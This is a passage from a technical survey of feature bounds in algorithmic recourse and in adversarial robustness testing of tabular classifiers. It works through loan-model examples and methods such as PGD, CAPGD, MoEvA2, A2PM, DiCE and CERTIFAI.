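Ustun and colleagues show in Remark 2 that, for a linear classifier without feature bounds, one feature that people can change freely is enough to give everybody recourse. If that feature has a nonzero weight w and a person's score is s, changing the feature by −s/w brings the score to exactly 0, the approval threshold, however low s was.

The feature must be able to change in the direction that improves the prediction. For example, if education can only increase and its weight is negative, changing it gives no recourse. The result also requires a linear model, since a tree ensemble's prediction stops changing at high incomes.

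According to Remark 3, bounds and an immutable feature together may leave some people without recourse. The proof is an example with three yes/no features that a person can change, each worth one point, and an immutable yes/no feature worth −2 points. Approval requires 3 points. A person without the immutable attribute can collect all three points and be approved, but a person who has it can reach at most 3 − 2 = 1, because the changeable features can't add more than three points.

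The same reasoning gives a quick test for recourse in any linear model with a range for each feature. The best possible score comes from setting every changeable feature with a positive weight to its upper bound and every one with a negative weight to its lower bound, while leaving immutable features unchanged. If this score is below 0, the person has no recourse. Suppose the lender deducts 2.5 points from anyone who has ever defaulted, and income may not exceed 60. The best score is 3.0 − 0 − 1.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 for someone who has defaulted and 2.0 for someone who has not. Raising the income bound from 60 to 70 would bring the first person's score to exactly 0, so the claim that past defaulters have no recourse depends on that bound.

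The word "may" in Remark 3 matters because a small deduction could leave everyone with a way to qualify. If a person can change every feature to any value within its bounds, Remark 1 guarantees recourse as long as the model approves someone, because the person could copy an approved record. The applicant in the first section had no immutable features and lost her recourse only because the lender would have refused every record in the box. An analyst can therefore check a proposed box by counting the approved training records inside it. If the lender approves people but none of them are in the box, the bounds are probably wrong.

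### Loose bounds with a cost

The case for the loose bounds that Ustun and colleagues recommend is that the errors they cause are easier to notice. Bounds that are too loose can produce a drastic recommendation, which shows up as a high cost, while bounds that are too tight can produce a false report of "no recourse", which looks the same in the output as a true one.

The percentile cost in their audits is called the maximum percentile shift. Let Q_j(v) be the share of the population whose value for feature j is at most v. The cost of changing a record x by a is

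cost(a; x) = max_j |Q_j(x_j + a_j) − Q_j(x_j)|,

where the maximum is over the features that the person can change. If somebody moves from the 40th to the 60th percentile of income and from the 50th to the 45th of debt, the cost is 0.20, the larger of the two shifts.

With this cost, an auditor can search once per person and use the result for any limit t on how far each feature may move. Let c be the lowest cost at which a person can flip the prediction. If c is at most t, the lowest-cost change respects the limit, so the person has recourse. If c is greater than t, every change that flips the prediction moves some feature too far, so the person has none. Suppose five refused applicants have values of c of 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.95. Three of them have recourse with a limit of 50 percentiles, and four with a limit of 90. A sum of shifts would not work, because a total of 0.60 could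 mean two features moving by 30 percentiles each or one moving by 60.

The shortcut works only when every feature has the same limit, measured in percentiles. The auditor cannot use it to test separate limits such as a 6,000-dollar rise in income and a 12,000-dollar fall in debt. If an expert says that some features are harder to change than others, the auditor can weight the shifts accordingly, but each new set of weights requires a new run.

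Percentiles can also hide drastic changes. If the highest income in the population is $200,000, then $201,000 and $5 million are both at the 100th percentile, and moving to either counts as the same shift. Loose bounds therefore still need an outer limit near the edge of the data. Ustun and colleagues set one by allowing shifts of up to 99 percentiles. Yes/no features cause a different problem. If 95% of applicants have no guarantor, finding one moves a person from the 95th to the 100th percentile, a shift of only five percentiles. The change looks easy because so few people have made it, but the more likely reason so few have is that guarantors are hard to find.

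Ustun and colleagues have a second cost function, for recommending changes to individuals, that weights moves near the top of a feature's distribution more heavily. For each feature, it divides the share of people above the old value by the share above the new one and takes the logarithm, then sums the results across features. A move from the 50th to the 55th percentile adds ln(0.50/0.45), or about 0.11, while one from the 90th to the 95th adds ln(0.10/0.05), or about 0.69. The maximum percentile shift would be 0.05 for both. But because the second cost is a sum, an auditor can't reuse one run for many limits.

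On balance, the advice is sound for audits, as long as auditors check the cost of recourse as well as how many people have it. It is less suitable for a letter to one applicant, who needs changes she can make.

### Asking the person

*Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu, 2023) lets people set their own limits. A refused loan applicant gives a lower and upper bound for each feature, divides the effort among the numeric features by giving them scores that add up to 1, and ranks the categorical ones. If she gives no preferences, the method uses defaults from a domain expert. The paper distinguishes hard constraints, such as being unable to bring a co-applicant, from soft ones, such as being reluctant to borrow less.

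One of its examples shows how a hard rule on one feature can force larger changes to others. Alice and Bob have the same record and each request a loan of 8,072 dollars over 30 months. Both would rather shorten the loan than reduce the amount, with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2. Alice is willing to find a guarantor, so the method recommends that she find one and borrow 7,372 dollars over 20 months. Bob is not willing, so he has to go down to 6,472 dollars over 10 months.

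Alice and Bob are hypothetical, and the researchers chose the preferences in the larger experiments or drew them at random. The only human evidence in the paper is a one-question survey of 40 students and employees, 60% of whom said they would like to influence a bank's suggestions by giving preference scores. The survey didn't test whether they could give accurate scores, and the question didn't mention ranges.

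*GAM Coach* (2023), which presents an interactive recourse tool, provides better evidence. Users set the lowest and highest acceptable values of a feature with a slider. They can also rate how hard the feature is to change, from "very easy", which multiplies the penalty for changing it by 0.1, to "impossible", which removes it from the search. The study recruited crowdworkers to play rejected loan applicants and analysed the 41 who passed a short quiz. Of the 63 plans they chose, 44 reflected at least one range they had set, and 33 of the 41 preferred a plan based on their own settings to the default ones.

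But their first answers were unstable. 88% of the participants who set a range changed it immediately, compared with 28% of those who rated difficulty. The paper attributes this to people needing a few attempts to learn how the settings work. The slider may account for part of the gap, because it has a separate handle for each end of the range. People also can't give a meaningful range for a quantity they don't understand, and one participant wasn't sure what credit utilisation was even after reading the explanation.

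Participants also disagreed about how easily they could change the loan amount, rating it "very easy" for six of the chosen plans and "impossible" for nine. No single range would suit both groups, which supports asking each person for their own. But the participants were playing a role, so their answers don't show how accurately real applicants would describe their own finances.

Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, compared two ways of asking people for feature ranges. The guided version let them set ranges only for the features in a proposed plan, while the exploratory version let them set ranges for any feature. One of the 12 participants said that the exploratory version allowed more detail but "took too much time and confused me". Ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly,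 which is unsurprising in such a small study. The researchers take it as well known that people find it hard to express preferences as numbers, so their guided version also learns from people's choices among a few alternative plans. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) similarly narrows down a person's costs through a series of questions. Such choices are easier to make, but they show only which plan a person finds less unpleasant, and both plans may be impossible.

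Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, measured how much it matters whether a feature is "hard" or "impossible" to change. They simulated applicants for a loan model with four changeable features and ruled out some at random for each person. They then used an exact search to find changes that would get the loan and produce a record at least as likely, given the data, as the original. The search succeeded for 96% of people when all four features could change, 80% with three, 54% with two and 22% with one. When people only ranked the features by difficulty and ruled none out, the success rate stayed at 96%, but 39% to 49% of people, depending on how steeply the penalty rose with rank, received a plan that changed the feature they least wanted to change.

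A person who describes an impossible change as merely hard has a good chance of receiving a useless plan, and calling a hard change impossible may rule out the only plan available. Budde and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, since a false answer only gets them less suitable advice. They note that this could change if a government or lender offered help to those without recourse, because people could then benefit from exaggerating their constraints.

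### Asking experts

Experts may know the columns better than applicants do, but their time is limited. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) presents DANCE, a search method that starts from the minimum and maximum of each feature in the training data. An expert can then add bounds, lock features that must not change and specify how features depend on each other. If a dependency specified by the expert conflicts with one learned from the data, the expert's takes precedence.

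That is sensible when the data are misleading, but the program then can't use the data to correct an expert's mistake. The main evaluation doesn't show how common such mistakes are. It covered 140 datasets, too many for experts to describe the dependencies in each, so the program learned them all from data. Only a case study with an email marketing company used dependencies that experts had checked.

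### When the parties disagree

Researchers who use the same dataset disagree about what people can change. For Give Me Some Credit, Ustun and colleagues treat every feature except age and number of dependents as changeable, including the three counts of late payments, and so do Yetukuri and colleagues. Budde and colleagues list only four features that a person can act on: income, real-estate loans, open credit lines and the share of available credit in use.

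Kothari and colleagues suggest checking whether such a disagreement affects the result. The analyst reruns the audit with only the "consensus constraints" that all parties accept. For Give Me Some Credit, that would mean fixing age and dependents and letting the late-payment counts change. Dropping the disputed constraints can only enlarge the permitted set. If a person still has no recourse, she has none under any party's version, so the disagreement does not affect her result.

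Suppose a lender says that an applicant's income could rise by up to 10, in thousands of dollars, and the applicant says it can't rise at all. Both accept that it won't rise by more than 10, so 10 is the consensus limit. Under the original loan formula, an applicant who earns 5 and has no debt scores −0.75. A rise of 10 would bring her only to −0.25, so she has no recourse under either limit. Another applicant, who earns 15 and owes 5, also scores −0.75. Paying off the debt would bring her to −0.25, and a raise of 5 would then bring her to 0, which is enough for approval. She has recourse under the lender's limit but not under her own, so the parties need evidence about how much her income could rise.

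To show that someone does have recourse, the analyst has to do the opposite and enforce every constraint that any party proposes, so that nobody can call the resulting plan impossible. Similarly, a claim that a model is robust to attacks is most convincing if the search covered everything that any party thinks an attacker could do. An attack is the most convincing evidence that a model is vulnerable when it stays within every party's limits.

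## Keeping an attack within the bounds

*Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems* (Simonetto, 2024), a thesis written with a bank, says that attacks usually enforce bounds on values but ignore other domain constraints. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 33 restricted which features could change, 38 imposed structural constraints, and only 13 did both and also enforced rules linking columns.

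### One round of a bounded attack

Many attacks use the gradient of the model's loss. The loss J measures how far the prediction is from the true label y, and its gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise with each column. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, which moves every column by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget, takes many smaller steps and projects the record back after each one. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang et al., 2025), which compares five attacks on 11 datasets, used ten steps of ε/10. Steps this short can leave some of the budget unused after a random start, because a column that starts at x − 0.5ε can get only as far as x + 0.5ε. A tester should therefore take longer steps or more of them.

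On a table, one round has seven operations:

1. Compute the gradient at the current record and turn it into a step for each column.
2. Set the step to zero in every column that the attacker can't change.
3. Add the step to the record.
4. Project the record to the perturbation budget.
5. Clip each value to its feature bounds.
6. Round the columns that hold whole numbers.
7. In each group of category columns, set the largest value to 1 and the others to 0.

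The tester then checks whether the prediction has changed and, if not, starts another round from the new record.

Suppose a lender's neural network uses income, debt, number of credit cards and housing status. A refused applicant earns 30, owes 4 (both in thousands of dollars), has two cards and rents. The tester allows changes of up to 12.5 in income, 6 in debt and one card, plus one change of housing status. Income must stay between 15 and 140, and debt between 0 and 60. One round might go like this:

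| After | Income | Debt | Cards | Rents / owns / other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 4 | 2 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Gradient step | 44 | −5 | 2.7 | 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.1 |
| Projection to the budget | 42.5 | −2 | 2.7 | 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.1 |
| Clipping to the box | 42.5 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.1 |
| Rounding | 42.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.1 |
| Restoring one category | 42.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 / 1 / 0 |

A budget of this kind limits the change in each column separately. Operations 4 and 5 then amount to keeping each value in the interval

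[max(L, x − ε), min(U, x + ε)],

which is the earlier formula for limits on change, with ε as both the largest fall and the largest rise. For this applicant's debt, the interval is [max(0, 4 − 6), min(60, 4 + 6)], or 0 to 10.

Rounding can take a value back outside the budget. If the number of cards is 2 and can change by at most 0.6, the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.6, but 2.6 rounds to 3, a change of 1. The tester can prevent this by first rounding the ends of the interval inwards. Here both ends become 2, so the number of cards can't change.

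Categories are harder to handle. If each 0/1 column has a budget ε below 0.5, the active column stays at or above 1 − ε and the others stay at or below ε, so the original category always has the largest value. *FraudBench* standardises its numeric columns, one-hot encodes its categories and then applies a budget of 0.1 to every column. Unless it also rescales the 0/1 columns, operation 7 always restores the original category, even when the attacker is allowed to change it. It is simpler to leave categories out of the numerical budget and limit the number of category changes separately, as in the example.

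The order of operations also matters. FraudBench first projects each loan to within the distance budget, then recalculates its monthly instalment from the amount, interest rate and term. The new instalment can put the loan outside the budget, and the benchmark's final feasibility check covers the domain constraints but not the distance. A tester should check both the constraints and the distance at the end.

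### When the columns share a budget

Many studies use a Euclidean budget, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to ε. A large change in one column therefore allows less change in the others. If a proposed record z is farther than ε from x, projection shrinks every change by the same factor until the distance is ε. The attack then clips the result to the box.

If the original record x lies within the feature bounds, clipping a perturbed record to those bounds also keeps it within the distance limit. Clipping changes only values that have passed a bound, and it moves them back towards their original values. This never makes the change in any column larger, so the total distance can't increase.

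However, the clipped record may not be the permitted record nearest to z. Take the loan applicant from the first section, who earns 30, owes 20 and scores −1.5. Suppose that income can't exceed 32, the Euclidean budget is 15, and the attack proposes raising income by 24 and cutting debt by 18, a distance of 30. Projection halves these changes to 12 and 9, and clipping then reduces the rise in income to 2. The score is now −1.5 + 0.1 + 0.9 = −0.5, so the lender still refuses the loan, and the changes use only about 9.2 of the budget. The permitted record nearest to the proposal also raises income by 2, but it cuts debt by about 14.9. It scores 0.09, so the lender would approve the loan.

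The nearest record is easy to compute. It has the form

x′ = clip(x + s(z − x)),

where s is the largest number between 0 and 1 that keeps x′ within the budget. The distance never falls as s rises, so a program can find s by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie.

Unlike a single-step attack, an attack with several steps can often make up the difference in later rounds. If it continues from the clipped record with two more steps of length 5 along the gradient, each followed by the same projection and clipping, the cut in debt reaches 14.6 and the score reaches 0.06.

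### Records that start outside the box

The guarantee fails if the original record is outside the box. Suppose the upper bound on income is 140, the budget is 12.5 and a customer earns 160. The interval would have to start at 147.5 and end at 140, so no value is permitted. A customer who earns 145 has an interval from 132.5 to 140, so the attack must cut her income by at least 5. If that cut alone changes the prediction, the test counts the attack as successful even though the box forced the change in income.

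As before, the remedy is to widen the bounds for that record, using min(L, x) and max(U, x) in place of L and U. The interval for the customer who earns 160 becomes 147.5 to 160, so her income can stay the same or move towards the box, but not farther away. This is suitable only for genuine values. If an age of −999 is still in the data after cleaning, the tester should remove or repair the record before the test.

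Few test records fall outside the bounds when the training set is large. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) takes its bounds from the extremes of about 915,000 training records of loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. With 47 columns, the 2/(n + 1) formula implies that at most about 31 of the 305,000 test records fall outside those bounds on average.

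### How scaling changes the budget

Neural networks usually receive standardised columns, so the attack runs in standardised units and the tester has to convert both the bounds and the budget. A budget of ε allows a change of εσ in the original units, where σ is the column's standard deviation. If incomes have a mean of $40,000 and a standard deviation of $25,000, bounds of $15,000 and $140,000 become −1 and 4, and an income of $30,000 becomes −0.4. A budget of 0.1 then allows values from −0.5 to −0.3, or $27,500 to $32,500.

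Rounding has to be done in the original units. If the number of credit cards has a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 1.7, standardizing turns two cards into about −0.18. Rounding that to 0 and converting back would give the applicant 2.3 cards.

Min–max scaling makes the budget depend on the bounds, which can reverse the result of a test. Suppose training incomes run from 12 to 900 because of one outlier, and the tester sets ε = 0.1 in min–max units. The attack can then raise income by 0.1 × 888 = 88.8. Raising the loan applicant's income from 30 to 118.8 brings her score to 5.94 − 2.0 − 1.0 = 2.94 without any change in her debt, so the attack succeeds easily.

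Suppose the tester uses percentile bounds of 15 to 140 for income and 0 to 60 for debt, and scales the columns by them. With the same ε, income can rise by only 12.5 and debt can fall by only 6. The best score the attack can reach is 0.05 · 42.5 − 0.10 · 14 − 1.0 = −0.275, so the attack fails.

| | Training minimum and maximum | Percentile bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Range of income | 12 to 900 | 15 to 140 |
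| Rise in income that ε = 0.1 permits | 88.8 | 12.5 |
| Applicant's score after the attack | 2.94 or more | −0.275 |
| Result of the test | Model fooled | Model robust |

The model and ε are the same in both tests, and the final incomes of 118.8 and 42.5 are well inside their boxes. The verdict changes because the width of the box sets the budget. The nested-sets rule doesn't apply here because it requires the same distance in both tests. If the tester had fixed the budget at 12.5 for income and 6 for debt, the attack would have failed in both boxes.

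He and colleagues scaled the numeric columns of all their datasets to the range 0 to 1 and tested the same budgets, from 0.01 to 1, on each dataset. On the full ranges of the Adult census data, a budget of 0.1 permits a change of 7.3 years in age, 9.8 in weekly working hours and about $10,000 in capital gain. The preprocessing that He and colleagues describe doesn't remove the suspicious value of 99,999 from the capital-gain column. Without that value, the same budget would permit a change of only about $4,100. At a budget of 1, an attack can move any value anywhere in its training range.

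Standard deviations are less sensitive to outliers than ranges, but outliers still affect them. If 1,000 incomes have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 25, changing one income to 900 raises the standard deviation to about 37, and ε = 0.1 then permits a change of 3.7 instead of 2.5. It is safer to choose each column's budget in its original units, such as dollars or years, and then convert it to the model's units. Readers can also judge more easily whether an attacker could plausibly overstate an income by $12,500 than by "0.1".

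### How four attacks handle ranges

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) introduced LowProFool, a gradient attack, in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. It keeps a running total r of the changes to each column and repeatedly adjusts r to reduce

J(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖,

where t is the prediction that the attacker wants. The weights v are larger for columns that correlate strongly with the label, on the theory that an expert would check those columns first. After each adjustment, LowProFool clips x + r to the minimum and maximum of each feature. It has no fixed budget and returns the record with the smallest weighted change among those that flipped the prediction.

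LowProFool clips the record but not r, which can make the search slow to reverse. Suppose r has reached −35 for the debt of an applicant who owes 20. The clipped debt is 0. If later gradient steps raise r, the debt stays at 0 until r has risen by 15. The penalty on r limits this overshoot, and resetting r to the clipped record minus x after each round would remove it. Ballet and colleagues write that an attack's values must be "bounded and rounded", but their algorithm only bounds them. In their experiments, they treated whole-number columns as continuous and dropped unordered categorical columns.

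Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, present CAPGD, a version of PGD that turns each domain constraint into a penalty. For a range, the penalty is

max(0, L − x) + max(0, x − U).

With a lower bound of 0, a debt of −10 incurs a penalty of 10, and any debt within the range incurs none. Each round of CAPGD has four stages:

1. It takes a gradient step that increases the loss minus the penalties, and projects the result to a Euclidean budget.
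2. It combines three quarters of that move with a quarter of the previous round's move, which helps the search keep its direction.
3. It projects the record to the budget again.
4. It recalculates any column that a formula determines, such as a monthly instalment.

CAPGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the objective, or if the step size was left unchanged at the last checkpoint and the best value has not improved since. The attack runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.

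The penalties discourage values outside their ranges without forbidding them, so a record can leave the ranges during the search and come back. A final check accepts only records that satisfy every constraint, stay within the budget and cause a wrong prediction. If a record ends slightly outside a range, the attack counts as a failure, even if clipping the value would have preserved the wrong prediction. Clipping takes almost no compute, so a tester could clip values in each round and keep the penalties for rules that are harder to enforce.

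MoEvA2 (Simonetto et al., 2021) uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients. It starts with many copies of the original record. In each generation, it creates new records by mixing the columns of existing ones and then randomly altering some values. These alterations stay within the feature bounds and leave immutable features unchanged. The search then scores every record on three quantities it tries to reduce: the model's probability for the original class, the distance from the original record, and the total penalty for broken constraints. It favours records that no other record beats on all three, and keeps some variety among them.

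Mixing columns keeps every feature within its bounds, because each value comes from a record that already satisfied them, but it can break a relational constraint. For instance, the new record might combine 12 open accounts from one record with a total of 9 accounts from another. The penalty is meant to weed out such records.

In those experiments, the columns ran from 0 to 1, and the Euclidean budget for the Lending Club data was 0.2. Changing a yes/no answer requires a budget of 1, and replacing one category with another requires √2, or about 1.41. No attack within the 0.2 budget could have changed a single category or yes/no answer, even if the attacker was allowed to. On a dataset of network traffic, the budget was 4, enough for 16 yes/no changes.

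*Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* (Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça, 2022) describes A2PM, which uses the range of each numeric column to limit values and to set the step size. It records each column's minimum and maximum separately for each class. To change a value, it multiplies the width of the range by a random number, by default between 0.1 and 0.3, and adds or subtracts the result. If the new value falls outside the range, A2PM sets it to the nearest bound. The user can restrict chosen columns to whole-number changes.

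An outlier can therefore make A2PM's changes much larger. Each change to income is between 12.5 and 37.5 when incomes run from 15 to 140, but between 89 and 266 when they run from 12 to 900. A2PM can only raise a value at or below the minimum and can only lower one at or above the maximum. If the maximum is 140 and a customer earns 160, any change A2PM makes to her income brings it to 140 or less.

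For categorical features, A2PM records the combinations of values that occur in the data and replaces the current combination with a random one from that list. The user can lock some columns, and the new values must then match them. A2PM can also update its ranges as new data arrive. With a momentum of 0.9, a maximum of 140 and a new batch whose highest value is 100, the maximum becomes 0.9 · 140 + 0.1 · 100 = 136. Updating the ranges helps with drift, but it can exclude genuine values from earlier data.

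### What black-box attacks need

LowProFool and CAPGD need the model's gradient, which a tree ensemble doesn't provide in a useful form. Black-box attacks need only the model's output for the records submitted to it.

| Attack | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|
| LowProFool, CAPGD | Gradients |
| MoEvA2 | Predicted probabilities |
| ZOO, which estimates gradients from small changes in the input | Prediction scores |
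| HopSkipJump, Boundary Attack | Predicted classes |
| A2PM | Predicted classes |

Query attacks can take a lot of computation. In the 2024 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues ran MoEvA2 for 100 generations with 100 new records in each, or 10,000 candidates for every record attacked. To save time, they combined it with CAPGD in an attack called CAA, which tries CAPGD first and uses MoEvA2 only where CAPGD fails. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 models. A2PM usually needs fewer queries. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) ran it for at most 15 iterations.

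ZOO changed none of the predictions of the tree-based intrusion detector that Silva and colleagues tested. A likely reason is that a tree's output stays constant between thresholds, so ZOO usually estimates a gradient of zero when it makes a small change to the input. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that the model is robust. A2PM fooled the same model on most records.

An attack that doesn't need the model's internals still needs bounds. A2PM needs representative clean records to learn its ranges. Simonetto and colleagues (2023) assume that an attacker with access to the dataset knows the range and type of every column. A real outsider may have to work them out from the application form, or by submitting values and seeing which ones the system rejects.

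A tester can add bounds to almost any black-box attack by repairing each candidate before passing it to the model. For example, when HopSkipJump proposes a debt of −10, the program clips it to 0, runs the model on the repaired record and returns that prediction to the attack. HopSkipJump then can't succeed by using impossible values. The tester should also measure distance on the repaired record, because an attacker would submit that one.

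### Clipping during the search or afterwards

Running an ordinary attack and clipping its final record to the box is easier than enforcing the bounds during the search, but it can miss attacks that would have worked. In the loan model, an unbounded search might return an income of 0 and a debt of −10, which scores exactly 0. Clipping the debt to 0 lowers the score to −1.0, so the attack appears to fail. A search that kept debt at or above 0 throughout could have left the income at 30 and cut the debt to 5, which is enough for approval.

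Clipping only at the end of an attack does no harm when the model is linear and each column has its own budget. The gradient then points the same way everywhere, so each value ends up at the same end of its interval whether the attack clips once or after every step. The results can differ when columns share a budget, because an unbounded search uses some of it on changes that clipping later removes. They can also differ when the model isn't linear, because the search may follow gradients computed at impossible records.

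When the rules are more complex than ranges, repairing the record after the attack can undo the attack. In their 2021 experiments, Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD and then used a mathematical solver to look for a nearby record that satisfied all the constraints. On the network traffic data, the solver found one every time, but the model classified them all correctly. On the Lending Club data, it found one for only 2.43% of the records, and the model classified those correctly too.

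Silva and colleagues saw a milder version of this with attacks meant to make malicious traffic look harmless. Without constraints, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump succeeded on all 737 malicious records. After a final step rounded values and restored categories, Boundary Attack succeeded on 12.2% and HopSkipJump on 48.3%. Some of the repaired records fell into a different attack class, which doesn't help an attacker who wants to avoid detection. Silva and colleagues propose enforcing the constraints at every step in future versions.

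The 2024 tests of CAPGD compared the attack with and without its repair stage, leaving the rest unchanged. Removing the repair from each round weakened the attack on the Lending Club data, where the accuracy of one network under attack rose from 2.6% to 17.9% and that of another from 6.3% to 30.4%. It made no clear difference on datasets of phishing links and hospital patients. This is only indirect evidence about clipping, because CAPGD's repair recalculates values from formulas and doesn't clip them to ranges, but it suggests that the benefit depends on which constraints a dataset has.

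A third option is to discard infeasible records after the attack. This wastes even more of the search. FraudBench found an average of 3.7 feasible flips on Lending Club data this way, compared with 2,071 when it recalculated the instalment at every step. If a tester can only repair or filter at the end, any record that passes the final checks and still fools the model is a real success. Failures are much weaker evidence, because they may reflect how the attack searched rather than how robust the model is.

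## Searching for counterfactuals within the bounds

If a counterfactual search fails, a lender may tell an applicant that nothing she could change would get her the loan. Before saying so, the lender needs to know whether no suitable record exists or the search missed one. A failed attack may similarly lead a tester to think a model is safer than it is.

### Three outcomes for one applicant

The loan applicant earns 30, owes 20 and scores −1.5. Suppose that repaying a dollar of debt is three times as hard for her as earning an extra dollar, so the analyst measures distance as

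d(x, x′) = |change in income| + 3 · |change in debt|.

Gaining one point then adds 20 to the distance if her income changes and 30 if her debt changes. The nearest approved record therefore has a higher income, and has a lower debt only if income has reached its bound.

| Permitted values | Nearest approved record | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income up to 200, debt down to 0 | Income 60, debt 20 | 30 |
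| Income up to 36, debt down to 0 | Income 36, debt 8 | 42 |
| Income up to 36, debt down to 12 | None | None |

With wide bounds, an income of 60 is enough by itself. With income capped at 36, the raise adds only 0.3 points, and her debt must fall by 12 to supply the other 1.2. If her debt can't go below 12, the best possible score is 0.05 · 36 − 0.10 · 12 − 1.0 = −0.4, so no counterfactual exists.

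That last answer is certain because the model is linear, so one corner of the box gives the highest score. No corner is guaranteed to do so for a neural network, so most tools search the box for inputs that flip the prediction and report any they find.

### Sampling and gradient search in DiCE

*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced the method behind the DiCE library, which looks for several different counterfactuals at once so that people can choose among them. DiCE offers several search methods, which don't all handle bounds the same way.

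The random search in DiCE makes 1,000 copies of the person's record by default and, for each copy, draws a new value for every feature from that feature's permitted range. It then replaces one randomly chosen feature in each copy with its drawn value and runs the model. In later rounds it replaces further features, until it has completed at least two rounds and found enough copies that change the model's prediction. If it finds more than the user requested, it chooses among them at random, regardless of how close they are to the original record.

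The width of the range therefore affects the answer even when the bound is far from the nearest value that flips the prediction. If the search draws our applicant's income evenly from 0 to 200, 70% of the draws reach the 60 needed for a flip, and these successful draws average 130. With an upper bound of 900, they average 480. DiCE can then simplify the changes to numeric columns, but only if it has the training data.

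Tight bounds make counterfactuals harder to find. When income runs from 0 to 200 and debt from 0 to 60, the lender approves 60% of the box. Capping income at 36 reduces this to 3%, and in a model with many columns the approved share could be far smaller. If the search finds nothing, it prints "No Counterfactuals found for the given configuration" and suggests trying different parameters. The message is the same whether no counterfactual exists or the search missed one.

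DiCE's random search applies the permitted range only to values it replaces. In its introductory tutorial, DiCE restricts education to a doctorate or professional school for a 29-year-old woman who finished high school. Both resulting counterfactuals keep her high school education and change her type of employer and either her occupation or her marital status. This is sensible if the range is meant to limit changes, but a user who wanted only records with a doctorate would have to check the output.

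For neural networks, DiCE also has a gradient search, which starts near the person's record and adjusts all the requested counterfactuals together. By default, it minimises

prediction loss + 0.5 · distance − 1.0 · diversity + 0.1 · category penalty.

The diversity term rewards counterfactuals that differ from each other, and the category penalty keeps the sum of each categorical feature's 0/1 columns close to 1. The program clips each value to its range after every step. After 500 to 5,000 steps, it rounds the numbers and picks one category for each categorical feature. Because the clipping applies to every column, a 45-year-old with a permitted age range of 20 to 30 would end up aged 30 or less, whereas the random search could leave her age at 45.

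### CERTIFAI's permitted set

CERTIFAI uses a genetic algorithm, which needs only the model's predictions. Sharma and colleagues call the permitted set W and build it from one set per feature:

W = W₁ × W₂ × … × Wₙ.

For a numeric feature, Wᵢ is an interval, and for a categorical feature it is a list of permitted categories, so W is a box. The user can make a feature such as race immutable by setting Wᵢ to the person's present value, and W can differ from person to person. In the paper's example, an explanation that requires raising income from $10,000 to $900,000 is useless to someone who can't do that, so the user might restrict income to between $10,000 and $15,000.

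The search first draws random records from W and keeps those whose prediction differs from that of the original record x. Each candidate c has fitness 1/d(x, c), so nearer records are fitter. In every generation, the search selects the fittest records, randomly alters values in some of them and swaps values between others. It discards any record that no longer has the new prediction, and after the last generation it returns the fittest one left.

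Sharma and colleagues ran the search on a neural network that predicts diabetes risk, with and without constraints on feature ranges. For a person with a body mass index (BMI) of 35.3, the unconstrained search lowered the BMI to 10.1, which they note is not feasible. The constrained search left BMI unchanged and lowered glucose from 115 to 71. For another person, the unconstrained search changed age from 34 to 44, and the constrained search lowered glucose from 168 to 89.

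### A robustness score that depends on W

The same search supplies CERTIFAI's robustness score, the CERScore. It is the mean distance from each input to its nearest counterfactual c*:

CERScore = E[d(x, c*)].

A higher score is supposed to mean that the model is harder to fool. Sharma and colleagues tested the score on 5,000 images and three image classifiers. The score ranked the classifiers in the same order as CLEVER, an earlier score that requires the model's gradients. For tabular data, they divide the score by the average distance between two records of the same class. On the diabetes data, the resulting scores were 0.074 for a decision tree, 0.387 for a support vector machine and 0.486 for a neural network.

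By the nested-sets rule, narrowing W can move the nearest counterfactual farther away but never closer, so it can raise the score without any change to the model. Dividing the score by the distance between records doesn't remove this effect, because that distance doesn't depend on W. The table applies the loan model to three refused applicants, using the same distance as before.

| Applicant | Wide bounds | Income up to 36 | Income up to 36, debt falls by at most 8 |
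|---|---|---|---|
| A: income 30, debt 20 | 30 | 42 | None |
| B: income 26, debt 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C: income 30, debt 12 | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| Mean of the distances found | 18 | 23.3 | 14 |

Capping income raises the score from 18 to 23.3, an apparent gain in robustness of almost 30%. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if the tester used the same W for both.

Sharma and colleagues' fairness test shows the effect on a real model. They ran the search twice for people in the Adult data, once with race or gender free to change and once with it fixed. For one person, fixing race lowered the fitness from 0.87 to 0.63, which means the distance rose from 1.15 to 1.59. For another, fixing gender raised the distance from 1.61 to 2.44. A third person's result was the same both times. The researchers read the increases as evidence of unfairness, because those two people could get the better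 prediction more easily by changing race or gender. But the same increases would also raise a distance-based robustness score, even though the model had not changed.

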